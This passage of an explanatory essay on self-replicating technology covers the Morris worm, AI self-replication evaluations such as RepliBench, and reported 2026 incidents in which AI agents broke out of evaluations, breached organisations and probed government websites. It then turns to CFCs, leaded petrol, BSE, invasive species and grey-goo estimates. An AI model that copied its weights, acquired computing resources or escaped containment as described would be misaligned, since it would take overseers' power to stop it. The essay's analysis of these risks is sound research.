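In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, gives a slightly different account of the mechanism. He found that one copy in seven never checked for others. The rest did, and when two met, one of them was supposed to quit. But it first spent a long time trying to guess passwords, and on a heavily loaded computer the check could fail. A better ratio would therefore have helped less than Morris might have hoped, because the other six copies didn't reliably quit either.

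The first reports came at about 9 p.m. At the University of Utah, the number of programs waiting to run on one machine rose to 100, when fewer than ten was normal at that hour. Princeton's main computer crashed soon after midnight.

The most common estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. GAO (1989), the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the evidence for this figure was weak. Somebody had reportedly taken an estimate that the worm reached 10% of the machines at MIT and applied that percentage to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer.

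The same researcher put the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory together reported losses of $172,500. The court put the cost for a single site at $200 to more than $53,000. Most of the cost was staff time, as the worm didn't destroy any files. Experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it do so.

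Nobody could send a message that would stop every copy of the worm. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT captured the worm and analyzed it, and by five the next morning the Berkeley group had published initial steps for halting it. That evening, a group at Purdue confirmed a simple way to prevent infection. Most sites were clear by the end of Friday, two days after the release.

The worm delayed the warnings and repairs meant to stop it. Morris telephoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions at 3.34 a.m., but the network and its computers were so overloaded that it took more than 24 hours to get through. A message that Spafford sent at 8.18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at nine in the evening. Some sites had disconnected themselves for safety and so couldn't receive the repairs. Shoch and Hupp had been able to stop their worm over the network because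 the network still worked and every segment was written to stop when it received their message, whereas Morris had deliberately made his worm hard to kill.

A court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

People wrote both worms, so neither accident is evidence against the claim that replicators are unlikely to arise by chance. But Shoch, Hupp and Morris, all skilled programmers, found it easier to make a program copy itself than to make it stop at the right number of copies.

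### Testing AI systems for the same ability

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. Any computer can copy the file. To replicate, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act by itself) would also have to gain access to its own weights, find a powerful enough computer, start the copy there and keep it running.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these abilities separately with a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

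The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and were weaker at getting a copy running on a new computer and keeping access to it. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks were simplified and in a real attempt the models would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing.

A score on separate tasks can easily be mistaken for a chance of success at the whole. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of completing all four would be

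0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

That is much lower than 60%, but it is only reassuring if there are no more attempts after a failure. With ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%. These numbers are illustrative, not AISI's, and in practice the stages are neither equal nor independent. But they show that the number of unnoticed attempts matters as much as the score.

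Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to produce a working copy of itself and to keep replicating across different computing environments, and scores the two abilities separately. This stricter definition matters because AISI found that persistence was among the models' weakest abilities.

AISI says that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there is "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

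### Models that have already made copies

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two language models had started separate working copies of themselves, Meta's Llama 3.1 in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. Sceptics objected that the researchers had asked for the copies and supplied everything needed to make them, so the models had done little more than install some software. The copies also ran on the same computer as the originals, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could find another computer to run on.

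Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes a later laboratory test that the research group Palisade announced in May 2026. One of Alibaba's Qwen models completed a full cycle of self-copying by itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed the task in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4. The test didn't establish whether a copy could stay active for long on the open internet.

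On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published its own experiments on whether models could find poorly secured household devices, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading without help. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models did complete it, but only in tests where Anthropic had removed some of the security.

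Anthropic warned that small models might be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It made that forecast less than three months before the deadline, so it will be easy to check. But the forecast extrapolates from simplified tests, and models that can replicate won't necessarily do so. Anthropic also expected such a replicator to spread slowly.

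File size is one reason to believe that. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes even if each parameter needs only half a byte. Sending one copy over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take 100 minutes. Morris's worm started on a new machine with a 99-line program.

Even if self-copying software spreads slowly, its spread may be hard to reverse. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic: "a replicator like this would be challenging to shut down". Its copies would be on many separate devices, with no central place to switch them off.

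### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation that was supposed to contain them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The reports describe agents in the evaluation finding a way to work together, not a single agent copying itself.

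Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that a software package published by one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. This case comes closest to the worms, because an AI model had released code that ran on computers outside the test. But the package was not a copy of the model, and nothing reported suggests that it copied itself from those systems to others.

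In October, Antena 3's *Modelele AI ar putea ajunge să se multiplice singure pe televizoare* reported that Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, had found that AI agents apparently tried to break into US and Canadian government websites. The evidence pointed to agents built by Google and OpenAI. This account doesn't mention self-copying either.

In the public reports of these incidents, AI agents got into real computers without anyone intending it, but none was seen to move its own weights and start a copy of itself. These intrusions weaken one reason for discounting laboratory results, which is that real computers are much better defended than simplified test systems.

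### Personas that users pass on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay by Adele Lopez, describes personas that spread from one user's chatbot to another's. Lopez had collected cases, mostly involving OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which a chatbot adopted a persona that talked about spirals, recursion and its own awakening. Some users became attached to a persona and posted texts online that the chatbot had helped to write, which Lopez called "seeds". When other people pasted these texts into their own chatbots, a similar persona appeared.

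If her account is right, this is a self-replicator whose parts belong to different owners. The text serves as von Neumann's description, the chatbot is the constructor because it turns the text into a persona, and the user does the copying. Nobody has to move the model's weights or break into anything. The user helps the persona reproduce, as the bumblebee helps the red clover in Samuel Butler's example.

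These texts could also evolve, because chatbots change them by rewriting them and users choose which versions to post. A text that makes readers want to post it again will become more common than one that doesn't, whether or not anyone wrote it for that purpose. Chain letters spread the same way long before chatbots existed, but they couldn't converse with their recipients as a chatbot can.

It is hard to show that one persona descends from another. Everyone who used GPT-4o was talking to the same weights, so two people who had long conversations with it about consciousness might have met similar personas without any text passing between them. Better evidence would be an odd detail, such as an invented name, that appeared in one text and then only in personas people had started from that text. Lopez's cases also came from public posts, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern was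 among people who kept their conversations private.

It is also unclear whether these personas are unproductive. Many users plainly wanted them, and by that measure the personas had value, though Lopez thought they were often bad for users. A persona also depends completely on the company that runs the model, which can change or withdraw it, though users can then try the same text on a competitor's chatbot.

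### Who pays for the copies

Self-copying software avoids most of the problems that have defeated designers of physical replicators. It doesn't need ore, motors or a way to make microchips, because people have already built the computers it runs on. But a program can't make more processors, so the supply of processors limits its growth, just as a space factory's growth is limited by its supply of "vitamins", the parts it can't make itself.

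Large AI models need expensive processors. Suppose that each copy needs rented computing at $2 an hour, and that an agent with $100,000 starts with one copy and doubles the number every day. The first day costs $48, but after 11 days the agent has spent about $98,000 and can't pay for the twelfth. Growth then stops as abruptly as in Drexler's bottle of chemicals, unless the copies earn enough to pay for their computing, as the ride-hailing app was meant to do. Renting a server also usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, which Albeu describes as a serious obstacle for an agent without human help.

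Software can run without permission on computers that other people pay for. Morris's worm used thousands of hours of other people's computer time, and the replicators in Anthropic's experiments would run on devices that somebody else had bought and plugged in, though only while the owner left them on. So far, engineers have contained the AI incidents by switching off the models. That works while all the copies are on computers the engineers control, but it might not be enough if other copies were running elsewhere.

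Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-copying may be most likely somewhere already set up to run powerful models. An AI company's own data centre has the model weights and the processors and software to run them, and the company pays for the electricity. An extra copy there would not need to earn money or rent computers, and would add only a tiny fraction to the company's very large bill.

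## What the history of technology shows about unintended side effects

Robert Morris didn't mean to crash thousands of computers, and nobody wanted a hole in the ozone layer. Inventors, farmers and doctors have also done a great deal of harm they didn't want. These cases are the basis of a common reply to the first premise. Although nobody wants an unproductive replicator, the good intentions of the people who build self-replicating machines are weak evidence that the machines will turn out well.

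Good intentions can fail because nobody knew about a danger, or because the people in charge knew and went ahead. More research would help in the first case but might make little difference in the second.

### Merton's five causes

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton was 26 when he published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936). He gave five reasons why actions have results that nobody planned:

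- *ignorance*, because people have to act before they know everything relevant, and finding out more takes time and money;
- *error*, such as assuming that what worked before will work again in new circumstances;
- the *imperious immediacy of interest*, when someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider the others;
- *basic values*, when someone feels bound to do a thing because it is right, and so doesn't ask what will follow;
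- *self-defeating prediction*, when a public forecast changes how people behave and so turns out wrong.

Merton's example of a self-defeating prediction was Karl Marx's claim that workers would get steadily poorer. It encouraged them to organise, which slowed the process. Warnings about runaway replicators could turn out wrong in the same way, if they lead engineers to choose safer designs. Merton also pointed out that an unforeseen result isn't necessarily bad.

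The engineer Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, helped to create well-known examples of both ignorance and immediate interest.

### A refrigerant that nobody suspected

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are all poisonous, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues looked for a safer refrigerant for Frigidaire, a refrigerator maker owned by General Motors. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, one of the chemicals now known as chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. It doesn't burn and is barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated both points to a meeting of chemists in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont sold it as Freon, and manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

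CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, and they eventually drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that protects the ground from most of that light:

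Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Predicting in 1928 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer would have taken remarkable foresight. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer only in 1930. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the signal for action to 1974, though it says scientists may have missed important clues earlier. James Lovelock, for example, had found a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, and wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard".

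British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, which release ozone-destroying chlorine. CFCs last for decades, so a UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over the Antarctic wouldn't return to its 1980 level until about 2066. Cutting production was still enough to stop the build-up because CFCs and chlorine don't copy themselves, whereas a replicator could keep multiplying after the last factory making it had closed.

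### A poison that people knew about

In December 1921 Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stops an engine from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment. Alcohol also worked, but engines needed much more of it, and no company could patent the idea. General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont made money from the lead additive, and drivers got more powerful engines.

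People had known since ancient times that lead is poisonous. Herbert Needleman and David Gee's chapter on leaded petrol, in a later volume from the European Environment Agency, takes its title from an old saying that lead "makes the mind give way". Public health experts raised concerns before leaded petrol first went on sale in 1923, and early that year Midgley took time off to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens more fell ill after lead exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

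At a government conference the next year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed. A committee then studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, for several months. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to continue the research. The industry paid for most of that research for the next four decades.

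The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol declined. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person.

Better knowledge of lead might not have changed the decision, because the companies took the profit while other people's children bore much of the harm. A runaway replicator would resemble lead more than CFCs in that people had warned of the danger beforehand. Butler published his warning in 1863 and engineers have discussed the danger for decades, although people might not foresee exactly how it would happen.

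The lead example also shows a gap in the first premise. Several companies gained from the product that put lead in children's blood, even though nobody gained from the lead being there. An unproductive replicator could likewise be a by-product of something profitable.

### The marbled crayfish

In trade, farming and medicine, people have spread things that can copy themselves. These are closer parallels to a self-replicating machine than lead and CFCs, which are poor models because they can't replicate.

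The marbled crayfish appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995. Every marbled crayfish is female, and her eggs develop without fertilisation into copies of herself. *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin* (Gutekunst, Maiakovska and colleagues, 2021) reports that marbled crayfish around the world are so alike genetically that they probably all descend from one animal. That animal's parents were slough crayfish, a species from Florida and southern Georgia that reproduces sexually. The marbled crayfish has three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two.

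It isn't clear whether this first animal was born in an aquarium or caught in the wild. *Procambarus virginalis Lyko, 2017*, which reports the species' arrival in Spain's inland waters, describes the founder as born in an aquarium. Gutekunst and colleagues found no marbled crayfish among 92 slough crayfish from 23 places. But when they read the whole genomes of 28 of these animals, two from the Everglades had three sets of chromosomes, as marbled crayfish do. Those two were probably sterile, but similar animals may occasionally arise in the wild and clone themselves, so a collector could have caught the founder.

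Nobody designed the marbled crayfish, which reproduces by cloning itself. Breeders and dealers profited because it replenished their stock, and some owners released theirs into ponds and rivers. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* that the number of animals released usually affects whether a population takes hold. Most crayfish need a mate to reproduce, but a single marbled crayfish can start a population. The species now has stable populations in more than twenty countries, according to *Dnmt1 mediates epigenetic restriction of invasive traits in clonal crayfish* (2026). The same study reports that 70% of the plants in a global database of invasive species are also clonal.

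The largest known spread of marbled crayfish has been in Madagascar. *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar* (Andriantsoa, Tönges and colleagues, 2019) reports that they arrived around 2005 and occupied about 100,000 square kilometres by 2017. They lived in a polluted city lake and in rice fields with water at 37°C. At the best site, two people could catch 154 in an hour.

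The government had banned the transport of live marbled crayfish after they were described as an ecological threat in an early survey. People sold them anyway, in bags of 60 to 80 kilograms. Live crayfish cost 500 to 1,500 ariary a kilogram, less than rice. Farmers raised them in their rice fields. The buyers got cheap protein, so this replicator was productive by their standards.

The harm to Madagascar is less clear. The main fear was that marbled crayfish would carry crayfish plague to the island's seven native crayfish species, but Andriantsoa and colleagues found no sign of an outbreak. Marbled crayfish may do some good, because they eat the snails that carry schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease that infects more than half the population. In a laboratory test, they ate all 28 snails in the first night. That doesn't show that they reduce the disease in the wild, or that they do no other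 damage.

### Cattle feed

British farmers fed their cattle meat and bone meal, a cheap protein supplement that rendering plants made from slaughterhouse waste, including the remains of other cattle. The practice gave the meat industry a use for material it would otherwise have had to throw away.

In November 1986 British vets identified a new brain disease in cows, bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE. The cause is almost certainly a prion, the kind of misfolded protein that Yudkowsky compared to a defective robot arm. Ordinary rendering didn't reliably destroy it, so feed made from an infected cow could infect others.

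If the remains of one infected cow go on to infect R others on average, then after n rounds through the feed mill one case has become

R^n

If each case led to 10 more, an invented but plausible value for R, three rounds would turn one case into 1,000. A round took about five years because infected cows usually took that long to fall ill. If the remains had gone only to pigs and chickens, R for cattle would have been close to zero. The feed still nourished cattle, but because it contained cattle remains, it also allowed the prion to multiply.

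The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, blamed this recycling for the epidemic. Many people had suspected a change in rendering methods in the 1970s and 1980s, but the inquiry concluded that the earlier methods wouldn't have reliably destroyed the prion either.

Britain banned feeding this protein to cattle in July 1988. Yearly cases still rose until 1992, when there were about 37,000, because many cattle already carried the disease. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban also developed it. Pig and poultry feed could still contain the protein, and mills made that feed with the same equipment as cattle feed.

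Britain eventually confirmed more than 180,000 cases of mad cow disease and slaughtered millions of other cattle as a precaution. The human form of the disease killed 178 people there. The feed that spread the disease had saved each farmer little money and beef buyers even less, and no one had weighed those savings against a danger of this size.

BSE is a useful parallel to aggregate replication. Slaughterhouses, rendering plants, feed mills and farms each had ordinary reasons for what they did, and together they carried the prion from one generation of cattle to the next without needing to know that they were part of a replicating system.

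### Kerr's bees

European honeybees did poorly in tropical Brazil, so in 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought queens from Africa. African bees were well suited to the climate but defended their nests fiercely. Kerr planned to cross them with European bees and breed a strain that was both productive and gentle.

The hives of African honey bees near Rio Claro, Brazil, had grids across their entrances that let worker bees through but kept the larger queens inside. In 1957 a visiting beekeeper removed the grids, apparently because they were getting in the workers' way, and 26 colonies left with their queens. Their descendants mated with European bees across the continent, advanced more than 300 kilometres in some years, and reached Texas in October 1990.

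Many of these bees kept the African habits of swarming often and attacking in large numbers. They have killed perhaps a thousand people in the Americas, and many Brazilian beekeepers gave up beekeeping. Others wore thicker protective clothing and kept their hives away from houses and livestock. Brazil's honey production recovered and then grew, and most beekeepers there now prefer Africanised bees.

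Kerr's bees had the vigour he wanted from the start, but breeding them for gentleness would have taken years, and they escaped before he had done it. In the wild, the bees that swarmed and defended their nests more readily reproduced more, much as fast-growing cells in a fermentation tank outcompete those that put more resources into making the product. A company developing a self-replicating machine could have the same problem if it got copying to work before the safety features were ready.

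### A vaccine that regained its strength

The oral polio vaccine is probably the best example of a replicator that people designed for a good purpose and deliberately released. Albert Sabin developed it in the 1950s from weakened live polioviruses. The viruses multiply in a child's gut and produce immunity there, and they can spread to other people and immunise some of them too. The vaccine is cheap, and volunteers can give it because a dose is a couple of drops rather than an injection.

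The weakened virus in oral polio vaccine mutates as it copies itself. If most people nearby are immune, it soon runs out of hosts. Where many children have missed their vaccines, it can circulate for a year or more, and its descendants can regain the ability to cause paralysis. Scientists first recognised an outbreak of vaccine-derived polio while it was happening in 2000, on Hispaniola.

Wild type 2 poliovirus, one of three types, last caused a case in 1999. In April 2016 about 150 countries therefore removed type 2 from their routine oral vaccine, hoping to end the outbreaks caused by the vaccine virus itself. But vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating in some places, and children born after the change had little immunity to it. Health workers then had to fight the outbreaks with more type 2 vaccine, which sometimes started new outbreaks. These outbreaks have paralysed more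 than 3,000 children since the change. The planners had expected some outbreaks but underestimated them, which fits Merton's category of error better than his category of ignorance.

Since 2021, health workers have used a redesigned type 2 polio vaccine that needs more genetic changes to become dangerous. It has still started some outbreaks, but far fewer per dose than the original vaccine. This supports the earlier engineering advice to make replicators resistant to evolution, though it also shows that careful design may reduce the risk without eliminating it.

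Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (2026) reports 183 detections of poliovirus in Africa between January and July 2026, a third fewer than in 2024. Of these, 133 were vaccine-derived type 2. Detections can include virus found in sewage, so this is not a count of paralysed children. The global target is to stop vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks by 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

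The polio vaccine has still done far more good than harm. Polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people in 1988, and the eradication campaign has prevented about 20 million cases since. A replicator that sometimes goes wrong can be well worth releasing, provided people watch for outbreaks and can stop them.

### How often introduced species cause trouble

All these cases became famous because something went wrong. A list of imported plants that died in their first winter would be much longer, but it would attract little attention. To judge how risky replicators are, we need to know how many have been released without causing trouble.

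Ecologists have a rough answer known as the *tens rule*. Of the species that people introduce to a new region, about 10% establish wild populations, and about 10% of those become invasive, so

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one introduced species in a hundred. The rule dates from work by Mark Williamson and others in the 1980s and 1990s, and it rested mainly on small groups of plants in Britain and Australia.

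Later counts have mostly been higher. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) tested the second step, from established to invasive, with data on 9,501 plants, counting a plant as invasive if it had negative impacts. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), an account from NE CASC, the US climate research centre where Pfadenhauer and Bradley work, proposes a "twenties rule" instead, though it says the old figure still suits most of the northeastern United States and nearby Canada.

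| Established species | Share that became invasive |
|---|---|
| Original tens rule | 10% |
| Plants in northeastern states and provinces | 11% |
| Plants, average for a country | 17% |
| Plants, average for a continent | 25% |
| Plants, range across well-studied environments | 7% to 34% |
| Vertebrates moved between Europe and North America | about 50% |

For those vertebrates, about half of the introduced species also became established. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives 25%, compared with 1% under the tens rule. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, likewise found that both mammals and birds succeeded far more often than the rule predicts.

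These rates may be too high, because an animal that escapes and dies may leave no record, while one that spreads will attract attention. Suppose records show 50 species that established themselves and 50 that failed, a success rate of 50%. If another 400 failed unrecorded, the true rate is 10%. The figures for established plants are less affected because they exclude failures, but people may still study a plant more closely once it becomes a nuisance. Researchers also define "invasive" differently, and a species can spread widely without doing harm.

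The evidence doesn't support a single rate, but it does show that most introduced species don't become disasters and that disasters aren't rare enough to ignore. Even at the original 1%, someone who introduced 300 kinds of replicator should expect about three to become invasive.

### How often warnings turn out to be wrong

A list of technological disasters also leaves out warnings about dangers that never materialised. The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons*, published in 2001, covered only real dangers that people had ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

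To look for false alarms, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) therefore collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner explain the test in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the agency's second volume. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk wasn't there.

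Only four of the 88 passed. About a third turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the precaution would have created a new risk of its own.

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu and southern corn leaf blight. The last two involved replicators. The blight fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop in 1970, and the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant more maize the next year because it wrongly expected the blight to return.

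In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. According to Hansen and Tickner, experts believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials feared they couldn't distribute it in time. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and some died as a result. The epidemic never came because the virus, though it could copy itself, didn't spread fast enough to keep going.

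Hansen and Tickner go further than their count of false alarms allows when they conclude that fear of such alarms is "misplaced". Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. He thought this could explain why the study found so few false alarms.

The study also can't show how often warnings are right, because it leaves out mistaken warnings that regulators rightly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Drexler's grey goo would be another example if it proved impossible, since no government ever regulated it. The 88 cases also came from critics of regulation, not from a random sample of warnings, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The count does show that lists of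 supposed overreactions are unreliable, and the same caution applies to lists of disasters.

### Where a machine would get the ability to copy itself

A perfect record of every introduced species would still leave the hardest question open, because all those species could already reproduce. The chance that an unintended replicator does serious harm is roughly

P(it exists) × P(it gets loose, if it exists) × P(it does serious harm, if it gets loose)

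For a crayfish, a bee or a poliovirus, the first term is 1, because each evolved the ability to reproduce long before people became involved. History is therefore evidence only about the other two terms. If the chance that a random fault turns some ordinary machine into a replicator is one in a billion, the overall probability is tiny whether the last term is 1% or 25%.

The side effects of CFCs and lead came from ordinary chemical properties that the products already had when they went on sale. A machine would have to get the ability to replicate itself from somewhere else. *The Next Evolution* notes that von Neumann's detailed design for a self-replicating machine had hundreds of thousands of parts, and those side effects needed nothing comparable.

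BSE comes closest to being an exception. Nobody knows where the first infectious prion came from, but it may have been a protein that misfolded by chance in a single cow. If so, a replicator arose where there had been none. But cattle constantly make the normal form of the protein, and a prion only has to change its shape. Evolution had already produced almost everything the prion needed to replicate, as the designers of the Z80 had for the programs that appeared in its memory.

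The biological record is therefore weak evidence against the second and third premises, which concern how a replicator comes to exist, and much stronger evidence against the fourth, that a useful replicator stays useful. It becomes more relevant once people have supplied the ability to copy, either by building a factory that can copy itself or by running software on computers that can already copy files. The worms at Xerox and Cornell ran on such computers and got out of control much as the bees did.

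A built replicator might be less robust than a wild one. The marbled crayfish's ancestors evolved to survive heat, cold, hunger and disease, but a factory's designers have little reason to make its machines as hardy. Some domesticated organisms have lost abilities their wild ancestors had. Maize can't scatter its own seeds, and the domestic silk moth can barely fly. Both depend on people to reproduce, which supports Phoenix and Drexler's view that production and foraging call for different designs.

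Needing people's help to spread is a limited safeguard, though, if people keep providing it. The BSE prion could not spread from one herd to another by itself. People carried it by lorry from the slaughterhouse to the rendering plant, and then to farms in bags of feed.

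## Whether an unintended replicator would be noticed and stopped

After vets identified BSE, Britain took nearly two years to ban the cattle feed that spread it. The ban still came early enough to end the epidemic, because the disease multiplied slowly. A response that slow would be useless against a replicator that doubled every hour.

How long people have to act depends on when they notice. If they notice a replicator when there are n copies, and can no longer stop it once there are N, they have

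T × log₂(N/n)

where T is the doubling time. If N is a million times n, that allows about 20 doublings. They would take 20 years for a replicator that doubled once a year, but only five and a half hours for one that doubled every 1,000 seconds, like Drexler's imaginary device.

### How fast grey goo could spread

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how much time there would be to notice and stop replicators in the worst case, in which tiny free-living ones eat all living matter. He took most of the speeds and energies from Drexler's designs.

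His smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and two arms, each placing a million atoms a second. The arms alone would need 35 seconds to build a copy, and Freitas allows about 100. He thinks a time of one second is probably unachievable, because arms moving that fast would overheat and make more mistakes. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10^15 kg of carbon, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10^15 kg of replicators. Starting from one machine, the time to use it all is

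100 seconds × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^−18) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or just over two hours. This assumes that every new part gets to work at once. If each machine must be complete before it starts building, the job takes 109 doublings, or about three hours. A 2018 estimate by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo puts the carbon in living things at only half of Freitas's figure, but that saves the replicators just one doubling.

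Shortages would slow the replicators down. Drexler's designs contain far more sulphur than living matter does, and Freitas calculates that waiting for sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, or three and a half days instead of two hours.

The replicators also have to reach their food. At the average wind speed, about 10 metres a second, they would take more than three weeks to drift halfway round the world. Somebody could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites, but an accident would normally start in one place. The wind therefore matters much more than the copying time in an accident, unless people carry the replicators around as they carried the marbled crayfish.

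### The waste-heat argument

Freitas's best-known result comes from heat. Building things atom by atom releases energy, and if too many replicators work at once they will cook their food. The calculation goes like this:

1. In his simplified model, sunlight keeps the Earth's surface at 281 kelvin, or about 8°C.
2. If the surface warmed by 4°C, it would radiate about 10^16 watts more than it does now. The replicators can therefore release heat at that rate without warming it further.
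3. Making a kilogram of product releases about 100 million joules. Freitas multiplies this by the mass of all living matter, 5 × 10^15 kg, which gives 5 × 10^23 joules.
4. Dividing the energy by the power gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, which he rounds to 20.

The division is correct, but the energy seems far too high. Freitas estimates that burning all living matter would release only about 10^23 joules, a fifth of what the replicators would need. The 100 million joules apply to each kilogram of finished machine, and there is only enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of machines. Building that mass would take 1.2 × 10^23 joules, close to what the living matter could supply, and the time would fall from 20 months to between four and five.

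The result depends even more on how efficient the replicators are. The programmer Hal Finney made this point in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), within days of seeing the paper, noting that plants already need only 38 million joules per kilogram. Freitas had described a faster replicator that warmed the Earth by 19°C and finished in seven months. Finney calculated that it would finish in about three weeks if it needed only 10 million joules per kilogram. Correcting the mass as well would bring this below a week, and the wind would then be the tighter limit.

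Finney's other objection was that the 20-month figure assumes a replicator that copies itself slowly enough to avoid detection until everything is gone. He thought people would notice the loss of New York regardless of the global temperature. An accidental replicator would not be designed to avoid detection and would copy itself as fast as conditions allowed. The 20 months are therefore the minimum time for a secret attack and a poor guide to how long an accident would take.

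The Earth's average temperature would also be a poor warning sign, because the oceans and the ground could absorb 10^23 joules and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree if the heat were perfectly mixed. Freitas argues that most of the heat would stay near the replicators, because nearly all living matter is on land and air conducts heat poorly. If so, local temperatures would be a better sign, and he recommends continuous satellite monitoring for unexplained hotspots.

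Replicators that ran on sunlight would largely avoid the heat limit, because the ground turns most of that sunlight into heat anyway. Freitas considers such replicators that build themselves from rock. They would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things, and by then they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents.

The shortest warning he finds is for airborne replicators that build themselves from the gases in air. They would copy themselves every 46 minutes and blot out the sun in two days. If people noticed when the sky was 1% dark, they would have 3.5 hours before total darkness. Dust monitors a million times more sensitive would extend the warning only to 14 hours, because the replicators would multiply a millionfold in 10.5 hours. These figures leave out the wind, so they too depend on somebody having already spread the replicators around the world.

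### Defences, and Joy's objection

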